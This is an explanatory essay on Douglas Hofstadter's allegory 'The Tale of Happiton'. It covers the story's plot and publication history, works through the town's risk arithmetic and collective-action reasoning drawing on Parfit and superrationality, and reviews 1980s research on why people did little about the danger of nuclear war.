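# Douglas Hofstadter's "The Tale of Happiton"

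## What happens in "The Tale of Happiton", and why did Hofstadter write it?

"The Tale of Happiton" is a short story in Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of essays on minds, mathematics and language. Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist who had made his name with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979, meant it as an allegory of the danger of nuclear war. The people of a small town learn that a machine in the courthouse belfry could kill them all at any time, and that they can make this less likely by writing postcards. They confirm that the threat is real. A few children and one teacher take it seriously, but nearly everyone else goes back to barbecues and mowing lawns. His point is that people can know of a deadly danger and an easy way to reduce it, yet carry on as before.

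Writers on such dangers now use the terms "existential risk" and "collective action problem", neither of which appears in the story. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Happiton faces one on the scale of a single town, since the machine would leave no survivors to learn from the event. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each person gains by leaving the work to others. Happiton faces this too, because a postcard protects the neighbors as much as it protects the person who writes it.

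### The plot

Happiton has 20,000 inhabitants, "give or take 7", and a courthouse bell that people can hear almost as far away as the countryside. One June, people near the courthouse notice a scratching noise just after each stroke of the hour. Curt Dempster climbs up to look and finds a robot arm, five dice, a camera pointing at a small pan, a microcomputer and an envelope addressed to the townsfolk. Each die has twenty faces, with each digit from 0 to 9 on two opposite faces, so every throw of the five dice produces a random five-digit number.

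Dempster opens the envelope with the mayor, Janice Fleener. The letter is from "Demon #3127", of Grotto 19, Hades. It explains that each time the bell rings, the arm throws the dice, and if all five land on 7, a gas will rise from pipes under the town and everyone will die in agony. The chance is one in 100,000 per throw, or about one in twelve per year. The demon loves postcards and bears the town no malice, so it offers a bargain. For every card that arrives on one day, it will slow the clock very slightly the next, so that the bell rings and the arm throws the dice less often. Each card must be handwritten, which takes about four minutes. A single card has almost no effect, but if every inhabitant wrote for half an hour a day, the bell would ring about every five hours instead of every hour.

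Hofstadter rules out the easy solutions early. Dempster wants to throw the machine into the street, until the mayor finds a note on the back of the letter warning of a hair trigger. A police officer inspects the machine and leaves it alone, the sewer department checks the ground, and between them they confirm everything in the letter. The mayor's thirteen-year-old daughter sits by the computer, watches several throws, and reports an occasional 7 but never two together. An old woman later dismisses the affair as newspaper talk, but nobody in Happiton has good grounds to think it's a hoax. Nobody proposes leaving town either, because an allegory of nuclear war has to exclude that option. The neighboring towns soon turn out to be poor places to flee to anyway.

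The local paper, the *Eagle-Telephone*, reports the news on its front page, and for a while people talk of little else. In the barbershop, Doc Hazelthorn, a pediatrician who also heads the City Council, resolves to raise the matter at Tuesday's meeting. In the same conversation he cancels his weekend golf because friends have invited him fishing. Two days after the discovery, the paper prints opinions ranging from alarm to fatalism to trust in the mayor. Only two of the people quoted have begun to do anything. Wally Thurston, who is eleven, has bought a shop's entire stock of picture postcards for $14.22. Andrea McKenzie, a high-school student who has nightmares about the gas, spends an hour a day writing fifteen or sixteen cards, though her parents have told her not to worry.

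Hazelthorn comes back from the lake with worse news. Dwaynesville, the next town down the road, has a demon in its church steeple that threatens the town with radioactive water, and New Athens, a larger town upriver, has one with an underground volcano. People argue in the streets about how anyone could have laid such traps unnoticed. Almost all of them agree that the town needs a commission to watch everything underground within the city limits and prevent another such outrage, though it would do nothing about the pipes already there. Dempster looks likely to lead it.

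Wally's father, Ed, asks the Jaycees, a civic club, to give $1,000 to a postcard campaign by the town's children. Enoch Swale, who owns a pharmacy and a motel and has never liked Ed, objects that Ed just wants to raise his son's standing. After a long debate, the motion narrowly fails.

Nellie Doobar, the high school's mathematics teacher, is almost the only person who checks the demon's figures. She finds them correct and tells the newspaper that the town has about an even chance of getting through any eight-year period. The story gets a bigger headline than the County Fair, and anonymous callers threaten to give her a fat lip, as if she were responsible for the danger. Later she calculates how much safer a given amount of writing would make the town, which is a more useful result. By then the demon is no longer news, and the paper prints her latest figures in its second section, next to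 the horoscope.

The town gets caught up in summer. The fair opens, the fireflies come out, and Hazelthorn's golf scores fall into the low 90s, though he sometimes shudders as he passes the courthouse. Andrea's best friend, Kathi Hamilton, writes cards for a few days and then returns to her coursework. Others Andrea asks are busy or laugh. Around the first of August, the paper's editor prints a very short fable, "The Disobedi-Ant", about an ant that plays instead of working, certain that its choice doesn't affect what other ants choose. Every ant in the colony thinks the same, and the colony dies. Andrea shows the fable to all her friends. Most of them like it, but none of them starts writing cards. Hofstadter thus put a second allegory with the same moral inside his own, and made it fail to persuade its readers.

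The gas never comes, and the story ends with people occasionally joking about the demon, enjoying the blue skies and mowing their lawns, "since they wanted the town to look nice". About six weeks have passed, or roughly a thousand throws of the dice, so the chance of disaster by then was only about one in a hundred. Ending with everyone dead would have required a very unlikely accident, and it would have let readers see the townspeople as fools who got what they deserved. Instead, the townspeople have had a pleasant summer, and the hourly danger is almost the same as it was in June.

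### Where the story appeared

"The Tale of Happiton" is one of seven pieces in Hofstadter's book *Metamagical Themas* that were not part of the column he wrote for *Scientific American* from 1981 to 1983. Readers often credit the story to the magazine. The mistake is easy to make because the column was also called "Metamagical Themas", the book collects all of it, and the story is headed "June, 1983", in the same way as the reprinted columns. The June 1983 column was a different piece, which became chapter 30 of the book, while "The Tale of Happiton" is chapter 32. Scientific American's *Metamagical Themas* index lists that column's subject as "The calculus of cooperation is tested through a lottery" and has no entry for Happiton under any month. According to the jacket text on Cut the Knot's *Metamagical Themas* page, the book contains every column "as well as seven other pieces".

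The postscript is later than the date on the story. In it, Hofstadter says the Doomsday Clock currently stands at three minutes to midnight. The clock is a drawing on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and its distance from midnight represents the danger of nuclear catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1984) announced the three-minute setting at the turn of the year, when its editors moved the hand forward from four minutes. Hofstadter must therefore have written the passage between January 1984 and the book's publication in 1985, at least half a year after the story's date.

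The *Clinton St. Quarterly* reprinted the story in its spring issue as Hofstadter's *The Tale of Happiton* (1986), with illustrations by Katherine Kramer. The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker then chose it for *Mathenauts* (1987), an anthology of mathematical science fiction. The Science Fiction Awards Database, in *Fadiman/Rucker*, lists the 1985 book as the source of the anthology's text and doesn't list a magazine.

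### Why Hofstadter wrote it

Hofstadter wrote the story during a tense period of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. When the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock to three minutes to midnight, they cited an accelerating arms race and "the almost complete breakdown of communication between the superpowers". They had moved the hand only forward for a decade. Their previous move, three years earlier, responded to new weapons that both sides had designed for fighting a nuclear war rather than deterring one. They had set the clock closer to midnight only in 1953, after the arrival of the hydrogen bomb. Hofstadter, writing from memory, connected that closer setting with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the postscript, he repeats a comparison he had heard somewhere, in which the two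 powers are like two people standing knee-deep in gasoline with open matchbooks, and one jeers that the other's is only half full.

The Doomsday Clock also supplied the story's central image. It doesn't tick; its editors move the hand now and then. Hofstadter took its setting to be a coded probability of disaster per unit of time, and he connected it with an estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war that he had read years before and credited to the scientist George Wald. The story's clock, which throws dice, combines the two ideas. Hofstadter writes that the story came easily once he had the metaphor, but the numbers needed care. He wanted the annual risk in Happiton to roughly match the real world's, and he wanted a realistic figure for the daily effort at which a typical person's work would begin to count. He settled on about fifteen minutes.

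Hofstadter had been using his column to work on the theory behind the story. Its June 1983 lottery offered a prize of one million dollars divided by the number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. Each extra entry improved the sender's chances but shrank the prize. More than 2,000 cards and letters arrived, some claiming so many entries that the prize came to practically nothing. In Happiton, by contrast, each postcard helps everyone a little, but hardly any arrive. In his farewell column of September 1983, Hofstadter used the word "defection" to cover both cases. He meant an act that tempts each person because it benefits those who do it while others refrain, but that leaves everyone worse off if all do it.

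A person can defect by doing nothing. Hofstadter noted that cooperating often takes more effort, while defectors relax and enjoy the results of others' work. His examples include playing loud music across the neighborhood, ignoring a drought, and giving no time to the arms race or famine on the grounds that one person can do nothing. In his view, such private decisions add up, so that "apathy at the individual level translates into insanity at the mass level". The people of Happiton are defectors by this definition, even though they are not greedy and hardly any of them set out to exploit the few who write.

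Hofstadter wrote the story to get people to act. He hoped that about 5% of adults in the United States would spend an average of fifteen minutes a day on political activity, and he closed the chapter with the postal addresses of two magazines and seven organizations that worked against nuclear war. He did not expect much to come of it, admitting "Trigger activity it may not". Failing that, he wanted to understand human nature better, and to learn what makes people so much like gnats above a freeway, blind to the truck a hundred yards off that is about to smash them on its windshield. The image fits his story badly, because the people of Happiton know about the threat to their town. They have sent the sewer department to inspect it and have read in the newspaper how great the danger is.

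Nuclear war seemed to Hofstadter the gravest threat, but he did not insist that readers work on it. They could choose chemical or biological weapons, population growth, American involvement in Central America or damage to the environment inside the United States, as long as they did something. The list goes well beyond existential risk, since nobody thought that a war in Central America would by itself end humanity. He found feeling missing in every case, and asked for "a healthy dose of indignation". There is plenty of indignation in Happiton at the start. Dempster splutters, the police officer is furious, and strangers telephone Nellie Doobar to threaten her, but as far as the story goes, none of them writes a postcard.

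## How great is the town's danger, and is a postcard worth writing?

The gas has an 8.4% chance of coming to Happiton in any given year. The machine in the belfry throws five dice every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and releases the gas if all five land on 7, which happens once in 100,000 throws on average. The town's chance of getting through a year is therefore 0.99999^8,760, or 91.6%, and its chance of getting through eight years is just under a half.

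Postcards change nothing except the number of throws. If the demon receives N cards on one day, the next day the bell rings once every X hours, where

X = 1.00001^N

Each card lengthens the gap between rings by a thousandth of one percent, and these increases compound. An online copy of the story has lost the exponent sign, which makes the rule look like a multiplication. The table assumes that all 20,000 inhabitants write the same number of cards every day and that each card takes four minutes, as the demon estimates.

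| Cards per person per day | Writing time | Hours between rings | Annual risk | Risk over 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 8.4% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 1.22 | 6.9% | 44% |
| 4 | 16 minutes | 2.23 | 3.9% | 27% |
| 8 | 32 minutes | 4.95 | 1.75% | 13% |
| 16 | 64 minutes | 24.5 | 0.36% | 2.8% |

The figures Nellie Doobar gives the newspaper are rounded versions of these, and they are mostly accurate. She puts the annual risk at one in 12 if nobody writes and about one in 60 if everyone writes for half an hour a day; the exact figure for eight cards is one in 57. She slightly overstates the effect of writing for an hour a day, which she says would slow the bell to one ring every 25 hours. An hour is only enough for fifteen cards, which would slow it to one ring every 20 hours. But she is right that the town could then expect to wait hundreds of years for its five sevens.

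### The fifteen-minute threshold

Her advice is worse than her arithmetic. When the reporter asks about four minutes a day from everyone, she answers that it "'twouldn't be worth a damn thing", and that writing makes a noticeable difference only at about fifteen minutes or more. Yet four minutes a day would cut the annual risk from 8.4% to 6.9%. In a town of 20,000, that means about 290 fewer deaths in the first year, on average. Someone who would live another 40 years without the demon can expect about 11 years, on average, with the bell ringing hourly. One card a day from everyone raises that to 13, which is well worth four minutes a day.

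The first postcards reduce the town's annual risk the most. The first daily card per head takes off about 1.5 percentage points, the eighth about 0.4, and the sixteenth less than 0.1, because each one removes about 18% of the remaining danger. Doobar goes wrong because she looks at the time between rings, which makes the early cards look useless. The first card per head adds 13 minutes to it, the eighth adds 54 minutes, and the sixteenth adds nearly four and a half hours.

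Doubling the time between rings doubles the average wait for disaster, but the people of Happiton die at about 75 anyway, so that time isn't the right measure unless the town cares equally about every year of an endless future. For the person with 40 years left, each of the first eight cards per head adds between 1.9 and 2.4 years, with no jump at fifteen minutes.

Hofstadter chose fifteen minutes with the real world in mind, but his formula doesn't produce a threshold. The mistaken threshold also does some harm inside the story, because the newspaper tells its readers that a small contribution is worthless. Andrea McKenzie's friend Kathi Hamilton cites the article when she gives up writing.

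### What one card is worth

Suppose that nobody else writes, that the writer will live another 40 years if the demon never destroys the town, and that a minute spent writing is as bad as a minute of life lost. One card slows the next day's clock by one part in 100,000. On average, that removes 0.00024 of a throw and cuts the day's risk by about 2.4 in a billion. Multiplying that reduction by 40 years makes the card worth about three seconds of life to its writer.

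Even three seconds is an overestimate, because someone who escapes tomorrow's throws still faces all the later ones. She can expect 11 more years rather than 40, so she gains about 0.8 seconds. Equivalently, the card, which took 240 seconds to write, delays every later throw by a little under a second, so everyone in town gains that much time.

A selfish person therefore shouldn't write, whatever her neighbors do. Even if they all wrote eight cards a day, one more from her would gain her less than half a second.

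The card also protects 19,999 other people. If they too have 40 years left on average, which is plausible with a life expectancy of 75, the card adds about 17 hours of life across the town, or nearly 5 hours after accounting for later throws. Even the lower figure is about seventy times as long as the card takes to write. If everyone writes eight cards a day, which takes half an hour, each person's expected remaining life rises by 18 years, from about 11 to 29. But each card is a net loss of nearly four minutes to the person who writes it, which makes this a collective action problem.

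The British philosopher Derek Parfit called such cases Contributor's Dilemmas. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he pointed out that most of them remain even if people care about their family and friends as well as themselves. This is true in Happiton, where a writer who cares about ten relatives as much as herself gains about nine seconds per card, less than the card takes to write. She breaks even if she cares that much about roughly 290 people. Modest concern for everyone in town is also enough, since she breaks even if she values each neighbor's life at one-seventieth of her own.

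### Kathi's excuse

Kathi defends herself to Andrea with an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A handful of cards from me won't make the slightest difference.
2. It takes 160,000 cards a day to make a big difference.
3. Practically nobody else is writing.
4. Time I spend on cards is time I need for World History.
5. So writing cards would waste my time.

The second premise repeats Doobar's mistake, and it makes the third look more damaging than it is. Kathi reasons as if the cards did nothing until the pile reached a certain height. Hofstadter describes a situation that does work like that, which he named Wolf's Dilemma after a friend. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, everyone who didn't gets nothing. A small doubt about the others is then a good reason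 to press, and since everyone can see this, everyone's doubt grows. If Happiton worked that way, Kathi would be right to stop as soon as she saw that she was nearly alone.

But each card in Happiton reduces the risk on its own, and it does so most when there are few others. The first card of the day reduces the next day's risk about five times as much as the 160,000th. Because practically nobody writes, Kathi has a reason to write more. Five cards would take her twenty minutes and be worth about 23 hours of life to the town. The first premise is false unless she means a difference to herself.

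Andrea doesn't make this reply. She says that if Kathi and everyone else did their part, they would reach the number. That is true, but Kathi controls only her own cards. Andrea also says that anyone who won't help adds to the burden on others. This would follow if the town had set itself a daily quota, because someone else would have to write Kathi's share. Without a quota, Kathi's refusal puts her neighbors in slightly more danger but doesn't give them more work. Andrea's best point is that Kathi may not live to go to college, so her work on World History may be wasted. Even this doesn't give Kathi a selfish reason to write, because her own cards barely change her odds of living that long.

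### Small chances and small effects

Kathi's first premise is close to one of Parfit's five "mistakes in moral mathematics", which is to ignore a very small chance even when it affects very many people or comes up very many times. In his voting example, one vote in a large marginal state has one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election, and there are 200 million Americans. Someone who cares about them all should vote if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting, because the number of people roughly offsets the small chance. His other example was a nuclear engineer who ignores any one-in-a-million daily risk of a component failing catastrophically. With enough components facing that risk every day, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

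In Happiton, each card has a tiny chance of preventing 20,000 deaths, and each throw of the dice has a tiny chance of causing them. According to an online *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, which was about the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. If the town applied Buffon's rule to each throw separately, it would ignore the demon altogether, though the town has only a 50% chance of lasting eight years.

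Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not justify ignoring the far future. Part of her argument would interest Andrea. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many cheap defenses, each very unlikely to work. Anyone who dismisses each launch because it probably won't make a difference will launch none, although launching them all would almost certainly stop the asteroid. Kosonen concludes that we plausibly ought to consider the chance that the whole group makes a difference. A commenter on a summary of the paper objects that a person can choose only among her own options, not the group's.

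The dispute affects whether to write a postcard only for someone who rounds small chances down to zero. Anyone who multiplies the chance by the number of lives at stake already has a reason to write. Multiplying has problems at the extremes, where it can recommend giving up any certain good for a minute chance of something enormous. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that theories which avoid this result have other unpalatable ones. But the townspeople's choice is nowhere near those extremes, since a postcard takes four minutes to write and 20,000 lives are at stake.

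Parfit treated small effects separately from small chances. In his best-known example, a thousand men lie in the desert in agonizing thirst, and a thousand others can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will be driven out to them. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If unnoticeable relief doesn't count, nobody has a reason to pour, yet together the pints end a great deal of suffering. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that we shouldn't ignore such effects, but found Parfit's arguments highly questionable, including his claim that a pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. Happiton is an easier case because a card offers a very small chance of a very large benefit, not a benefit too small to notice. Parfit said it isn't plausible to treat a very small chance as no chance.

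In the book, Parfit preferred to explain the duty to pour by saying that each person belongs to a group that together relieves the men's thirst. Parfit (1988) took this back in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, and argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain the duty. He thought it can't matter whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from a rain gutter, only what one more pint would do. He also distinguished three kinds of case. In some there is a threshold, so an extra act may do nothing; in others every act does the same amount of good; and in others the good done by each extra act slowly declines. Kathi treats postcards as the first kind, but they are the third.

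The draft also suggests that people who can't feel the importance of a thinly spread effect imagine all of it falling on one person. Kathi's five cards would then give a single neighbor almost another day of life, which makes it harder to refuse to write them.

### Superrationality

The newspaper's fable about the Disobedi-Ant offers a different argument against Kathi. The ant is right that its idleness doesn't cause anyone else's, but it wrongly thinks it is unusual. If it had known how alike the ants were, it could have predicted the colony's fate from its own mood.

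The fable draws on Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which holds that people who reason alike about a shared dilemma will choose alike, so each should choose what would be best if everyone chose it. He compared the dilemma to an arithmetic problem. A schoolgirl who divides 507 by 13 and gets 39 knows that a boy in another state will also get 39 if he does it correctly. Likewise, if the dilemma has a rational answer, all rational players will find it, so they need to compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing.

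He tried this on twenty friends in 1983. He sent each of them a letter asking for one choice, C for cooperate or D for defect, that would count against all nineteen other players. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. *Scientific American* put up the money. He told the players not to consult anyone and to care only about their own winnings. Each player would make $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

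Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and only six cooperated. Each defector made $43 and each cooperator $15. The cooperators he quotes didn't give superrational reasons. One flipped a coin, one didn't want to appear in an international magazine as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice and then defected, arguing as Kathi does that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

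Twenty friends of one writer are a small and odd sample, but the result counts against the theory. The friends were clever, and many of them thought hard about the same letter, yet they didn't converge on one answer. Some still defended defection after Hofstadter explained his reasoning. The logician Raymond Smullyan insisted that he would defect even against his own clone.

The main objection, from Nagel, is that my choice doesn't cause yours. Hofstadter agreed that it doesn't. When the schoolgirl corrects a 49 to a 39, the answers in the other children's envelopes stay the same, and only her belief about them changes. So a defector can say that good news about the others is not a benefit he has produced. He can compare the $43 he took home with the $18 he would have made if he alone had switched, and conclude that he did well to defect, but Hofstadter compares the $43 with the $57 everyone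 would have made if all had cooperated, and says the defectors did badly. Parfit sided with the defectors on this narrow point. He argued that an act can't be irrational in self-interested terms if someone knows it will be better for himself, even if everyone is worse off when all act that way.

Hofstadter also says that individual apathy adds up to mass insanity. He thought that people who understand their joint situation and still look after only themselves are irrational as individuals too. The town's collective behavior is certainly insane, since it gives up 18 years of life per person to save half an hour a day. But a selfish resident who has correctly worked out what is best for herself has not made an error.

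The experiment is consistent with a weaker version of superrationality. Hofstadter noticed that the first seven players he quoted split five to two for defection, which would have predicted the final count almost exactly. People's choices are therefore some evidence of what others like them will choose, and a person could treat that evidence as a reason to act. In the game with twenty friends, the evidence would have to be strong. Cooperating makes sense only if a player expects the others' cooperation rate to be at least 33 percentage points higher when she cooperates than when she defects. Much weaker evidence is enough in Happiton, where a card is worth writing if the decision to write it is a sign of about 285 extra cards from other people, or one for every seventy inhabitants.

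Andrea has asked her friends, her sister's boyfriend, the electrician and an old woman across the street, and every hour she listens to a bell that is hardly any slower. In June, her own choice might have been evidence of what her neighbors would do, but by August she already knows. A superrational player cooperates because she expects others who think as she does to cooperate too, and when they plainly don't, she no longer has that reason. Hofstadter suspected that civilizations whose members accept superrationality outlast the others. Even if he was right, that gives Andrea no reason to write cards in a town that doesn't accept it. Andrea is the sanest teenager in Happiton, but she isn't acting superrationally by Hofstadter's own definition.

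Concern for other people better explains why Andrea writes. An hour of her writing is worth about 70 hours of life to the town while hardly anyone else writes, and it would still be worth about 36 if everyone wrote eight cards a day. Parfit called this motive "sufficient altruism" and listed it with three others that can solve such dilemmas. Two of those are not much use to her. People who keep their word could promise to write if everyone else did, but nobody in Happiton proposes such a pact. People who hate to free-ride would write if others were writing, but few of Andrea's neighbors are. The third motive comes from asking what would happen if everyone did the same, and she may well feel that one too, since she keeps asking her friends this question.

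Parfit also recognized political solutions, such as taxes, which don't require people to become better. Doobar calculates that 1,250 people writing full-time could slow the bell to about one ring every five hours, so Happiton could tax everyone and pay one inhabitant in sixteen to write. But somebody has to campaign for the tax, and the campaigner bears the burden while the whole town shares the benefit, so the same dilemma arises over who will campaign. Parfit thought that solving this often takes a few people who will do their share regardless of what others do. Ed Thurston tried it on a small scale with the Jaycees and lost.

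## Why do people who believe in the danger carry on as before?

Hofstadter blames a failure of imagination. The people of Happiton accept that the gas may come, but they never picture it happening to them, and a fine summer affects them more than a number in the newspaper. The fireflies and barbecues bother Andrea because they are the same as in any other year. She can't understand why Kathi, who loves history, doesn't see that events could affect her own life. The rest of the town has at most a vague sense that something is wrong. In the postscript, Hofstadter makes the same complaint about nuclear war, that most people refuse to absorb the danger enough to change their daily behavior.

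If Hofstadter was right, making the danger vivid should get people to act. Researchers in the 1980s tested a similar idea, but the townspeople's excuses in the story already give reason to doubt it.

### The excuses

| Who | Reason for not writing | Kind of excuse | Failure of imagination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank Hoople, school janitor | If the bullet has your name on it, it will hit you | Fatalism | No |
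| Ned Furdy, who spends his days in a bar | The mayor and council know what they're doing | Leaving it to officials | Partly |
| Mr. Hobbs, electrician | He repairs air conditioners 11 or 12 hours a day | No time | No |
| Wayne, lifeguard and football player | Work, practice and better things to do | No time | Probably |
| Granny Sparks, nearly 85 | Newspapers print malarkey, and nothing has changed | Denial | Yes |
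| Andrea's parents | Things have a way of working out | Optimism | Yes |
| Kathi Hamilton | A few cards make no difference | Futility | No |
| Most others | They give none, and joke about the demon | Habit | Yes |

Hoople can easily imagine disaster, but he wrongly thinks that nothing can make it less likely, even though the demon's letter explains what would. Mr. Hobbs has a big family and school fees to pay, and even Andrea accepts that he is telling the truth. He could probably find four minutes to write a card, but imagining the gas more clearly wouldn't give him more free time.

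Furdy's excuse would be reasonable if the officials were doing something. Most people leave sewers and bridges to the authorities, and that doesn't mean they lack imagination. But Doc Hazelthorn, who heads the City Council, isn't sure what he and the council could do. Hazelthorn also fits Hofstadter's explanation poorly, because he sometimes shudders as he passes the courthouse and still doesn't write. Andrea, who has nightmares about the gas and writes every day, fits it better.

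### Number numbness

A year before the story, Hofstadter had written about a similar failing, people's inability to feel the difference between very large numbers, which he called number numbness. His column *On Number Numbness* (1982) opens with a professor who says that the earth will fall into the sun in about a billion years. A frightened listener asks her to repeat the figure and sighs with relief, having thought she said a million. Hofstadter found newspaper headlines about a trillion dollars of defense spending even funnier, and worried that the average citizen wouldn't get the joke. Brubaker (2020) points out in *How Big is a Billion?* that the column is playful but has a serious purpose, to make readers grasp what such military budgets mean.

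Number numbness explains less of the town's inaction than one might expect. A chance of one in 100,000 per hour may well mean little to people, but Nellie Doobar converted it into a coin toss over eight years, which anyone can understand. The angry calls she received suggest that the townspeople felt the danger strongly at first. The calls died down within days, and number numbness doesn't explain why the feeling faded.

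The idea applies better to the postcards. Kathi, who is very bright, sees only that her handful is tiny beside the 160,000 a day she thinks the town needs. She has no feeling for what a tiny reduction in risk is worth when 20,000 people share it.

### What Americans thought about nuclear war

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than fifty studies of how Americans thought, felt and acted about nuclear war. Most were surveys of adults, and together they covered the four decades from 1945. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet they seldom worried about it, and Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing."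 About 77% favored a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but hardly any wrote to their representatives, gave money to antinuclear groups or signed petitions.

This looks very much like Happiton, although the danger these people believed in was smaller. One chance in three over 40 years is about 1% a year, compared with 8.4% in the story. Some of their attitudes also match those of Hofstadter's characters. One preliminary survey identified "romanticists", who trusted human goodness to prevent a war, and "hedonists", who thought the prospect of war justified enjoying themselves now. Furdy, who advises everyone to eat, drink and be merry, would have been a hedonist.

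Some of the evidence supports Hofstadter's explanation. People asked by telephone to describe nuclear war gave about twice as much abstract material as concrete, and said more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human misery. Antinuclear activists resembled the survivors more than their neighbors did. They thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, and pictured dismembered bodies and people screaming. This is only a correlation, though, and activism may itself produce such images, since activists go to talks and films about the bomb's effects.

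Activists also differed from other people in believing that citizens could help prevent a war, a belief psychologists call political efficacy. Fiske found that efficacy and frequent thought about the issue distinguished activists more clearly than fear did. Activists reported more worry in some studies, but the differences in feeling were less consistent. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987), a later version of the review, again reported that efficacy and attention seemed to set activists apart.

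Survivalists took the danger of nuclear war as seriously as the activists did, but they responded to it very differently. They thought war was likely and believed that people could survive it but not prevent it, so they built shelters and stored food. They did not report much worry.

Fiske doubted that the public's inaction needed a special explanation. Most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and if they are right that their efforts would change nothing, doing nothing isn't irrational. This defense is weaker in Happiton, because the demon has published the formula and everyone can hear the result on the hour. A resident can correctly say that her own cards do little for her, but she can't claim more than that.

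### *The Day After*

In November 1983, five months after the date on Hofstadter's story, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. It follows ordinary people in the Midwest, and its makers wanted viewers to see what such a war would do to lives like their own. This was almost exactly the remedy Hofstadter's explanation suggests. According to Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, about 100 million people watched. Antinuclear groups hoped the film would bring them recruits, conservatives feared mass hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone. Doctors cleared their schedules for the next day, but the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

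The film hardly changed anyone's political opinions. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports national telephone surveys taken on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it aired. The surveys found no change in views about weapons or nuclear war, and no new antinuclear movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose arms policies the antinuclear groups opposed. More than a dozen other reports in Fiske's review also found that policy preferences stayed the same. This is only weak evidence against Hofstadter, since most Americans already supported a freeze, just as everyone in Happiton would prefer not to be gassed. Testing his explanation requires knowing whether viewers did anything.

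Some viewers did a little. Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard took a day to count its calls and that ABC received about 1,000, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers. Fiske found no flood of letters or calls to the government or the press. People called an antinuclear telephone number and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mainly to ask for information. Viewers also thought about nuclear war more often. So did people who hadn't seen the film, which suggests that the publicity mattered as much as the images. The effect faded within weeks. One high-school student said that he and his friends discussed the film for a few days and then tired of it, much as the people of Happiton tired of discussing their demon.

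For a household survey, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. After the film, people felt more passive about nuclear war, were less keen to survive one and had less faith in their own influence. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched. But an intention is easy to state in a survey, and Fiske's review of the research found no effect on political efficacy. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, followed 63 students and found that viewers came away more hostile to nuclear weapons. This didn't support Steyaert's prediction that the film would weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war because it frightened them without showing them a way out.

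An experiment at Hofstra University measured what people did, and is the closest real counterpart to the postcards. *Effects of abstract and concrete antinuclear filmed presentations on participation* reports that 254 students watched a half-hour film about the aftermath of a nuclear explosion, a factual film about missiles and the arms race, or no film. Students who wanted more information could leave a name and address. Within a day they received an antinuclear petition in the mail, with a request to sign it, collect more signatures and send it back. The kind of film made no difference to how many students were interested or how many signatures they gathered. The experimenters assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and had only nine classes, so they could have missed a modest effect. But if failure to imagine the danger were the main obstacle, the film about the explosion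 should have had a clear advantage.

Vivid information can still change what people think. In a survey experiment by Koch and Wells, summarized in Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022), vivid details of a nuclear attack's consequences made Americans less willing to support using nuclear weapons. Koch and Wells did not ask participants to spend an hour a day on the problem, which is what Andrea asks of her friends.

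### Numb or discouraged?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, explained the public's calm differently, as psychic numbing, a loss of feeling in the face of mass death. *Scared stiff*, a 1986 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article advising peace activists, explained that numbing could prevent action because constant fear of nuclear war is unbearable, and the effort of suppressing it leaves people without the energy to act. If so, Hofstadter's remedy could make matters worse, since a more frightening picture gives people more fear to suppress.

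It is hard to tell a numb person from one who just isn't very frightened. *Scared stiff* argues that Americans know how serious the danger is and report little fear, so they must be holding their fear down. But they would also report little fear if they felt little. Therapists did find deep dread in some patients, but those patients were not typical of the public. Fiske warned that psychologists who worried about nuclear war themselves might too easily assume that everyone else shared their alarm and had buried it.

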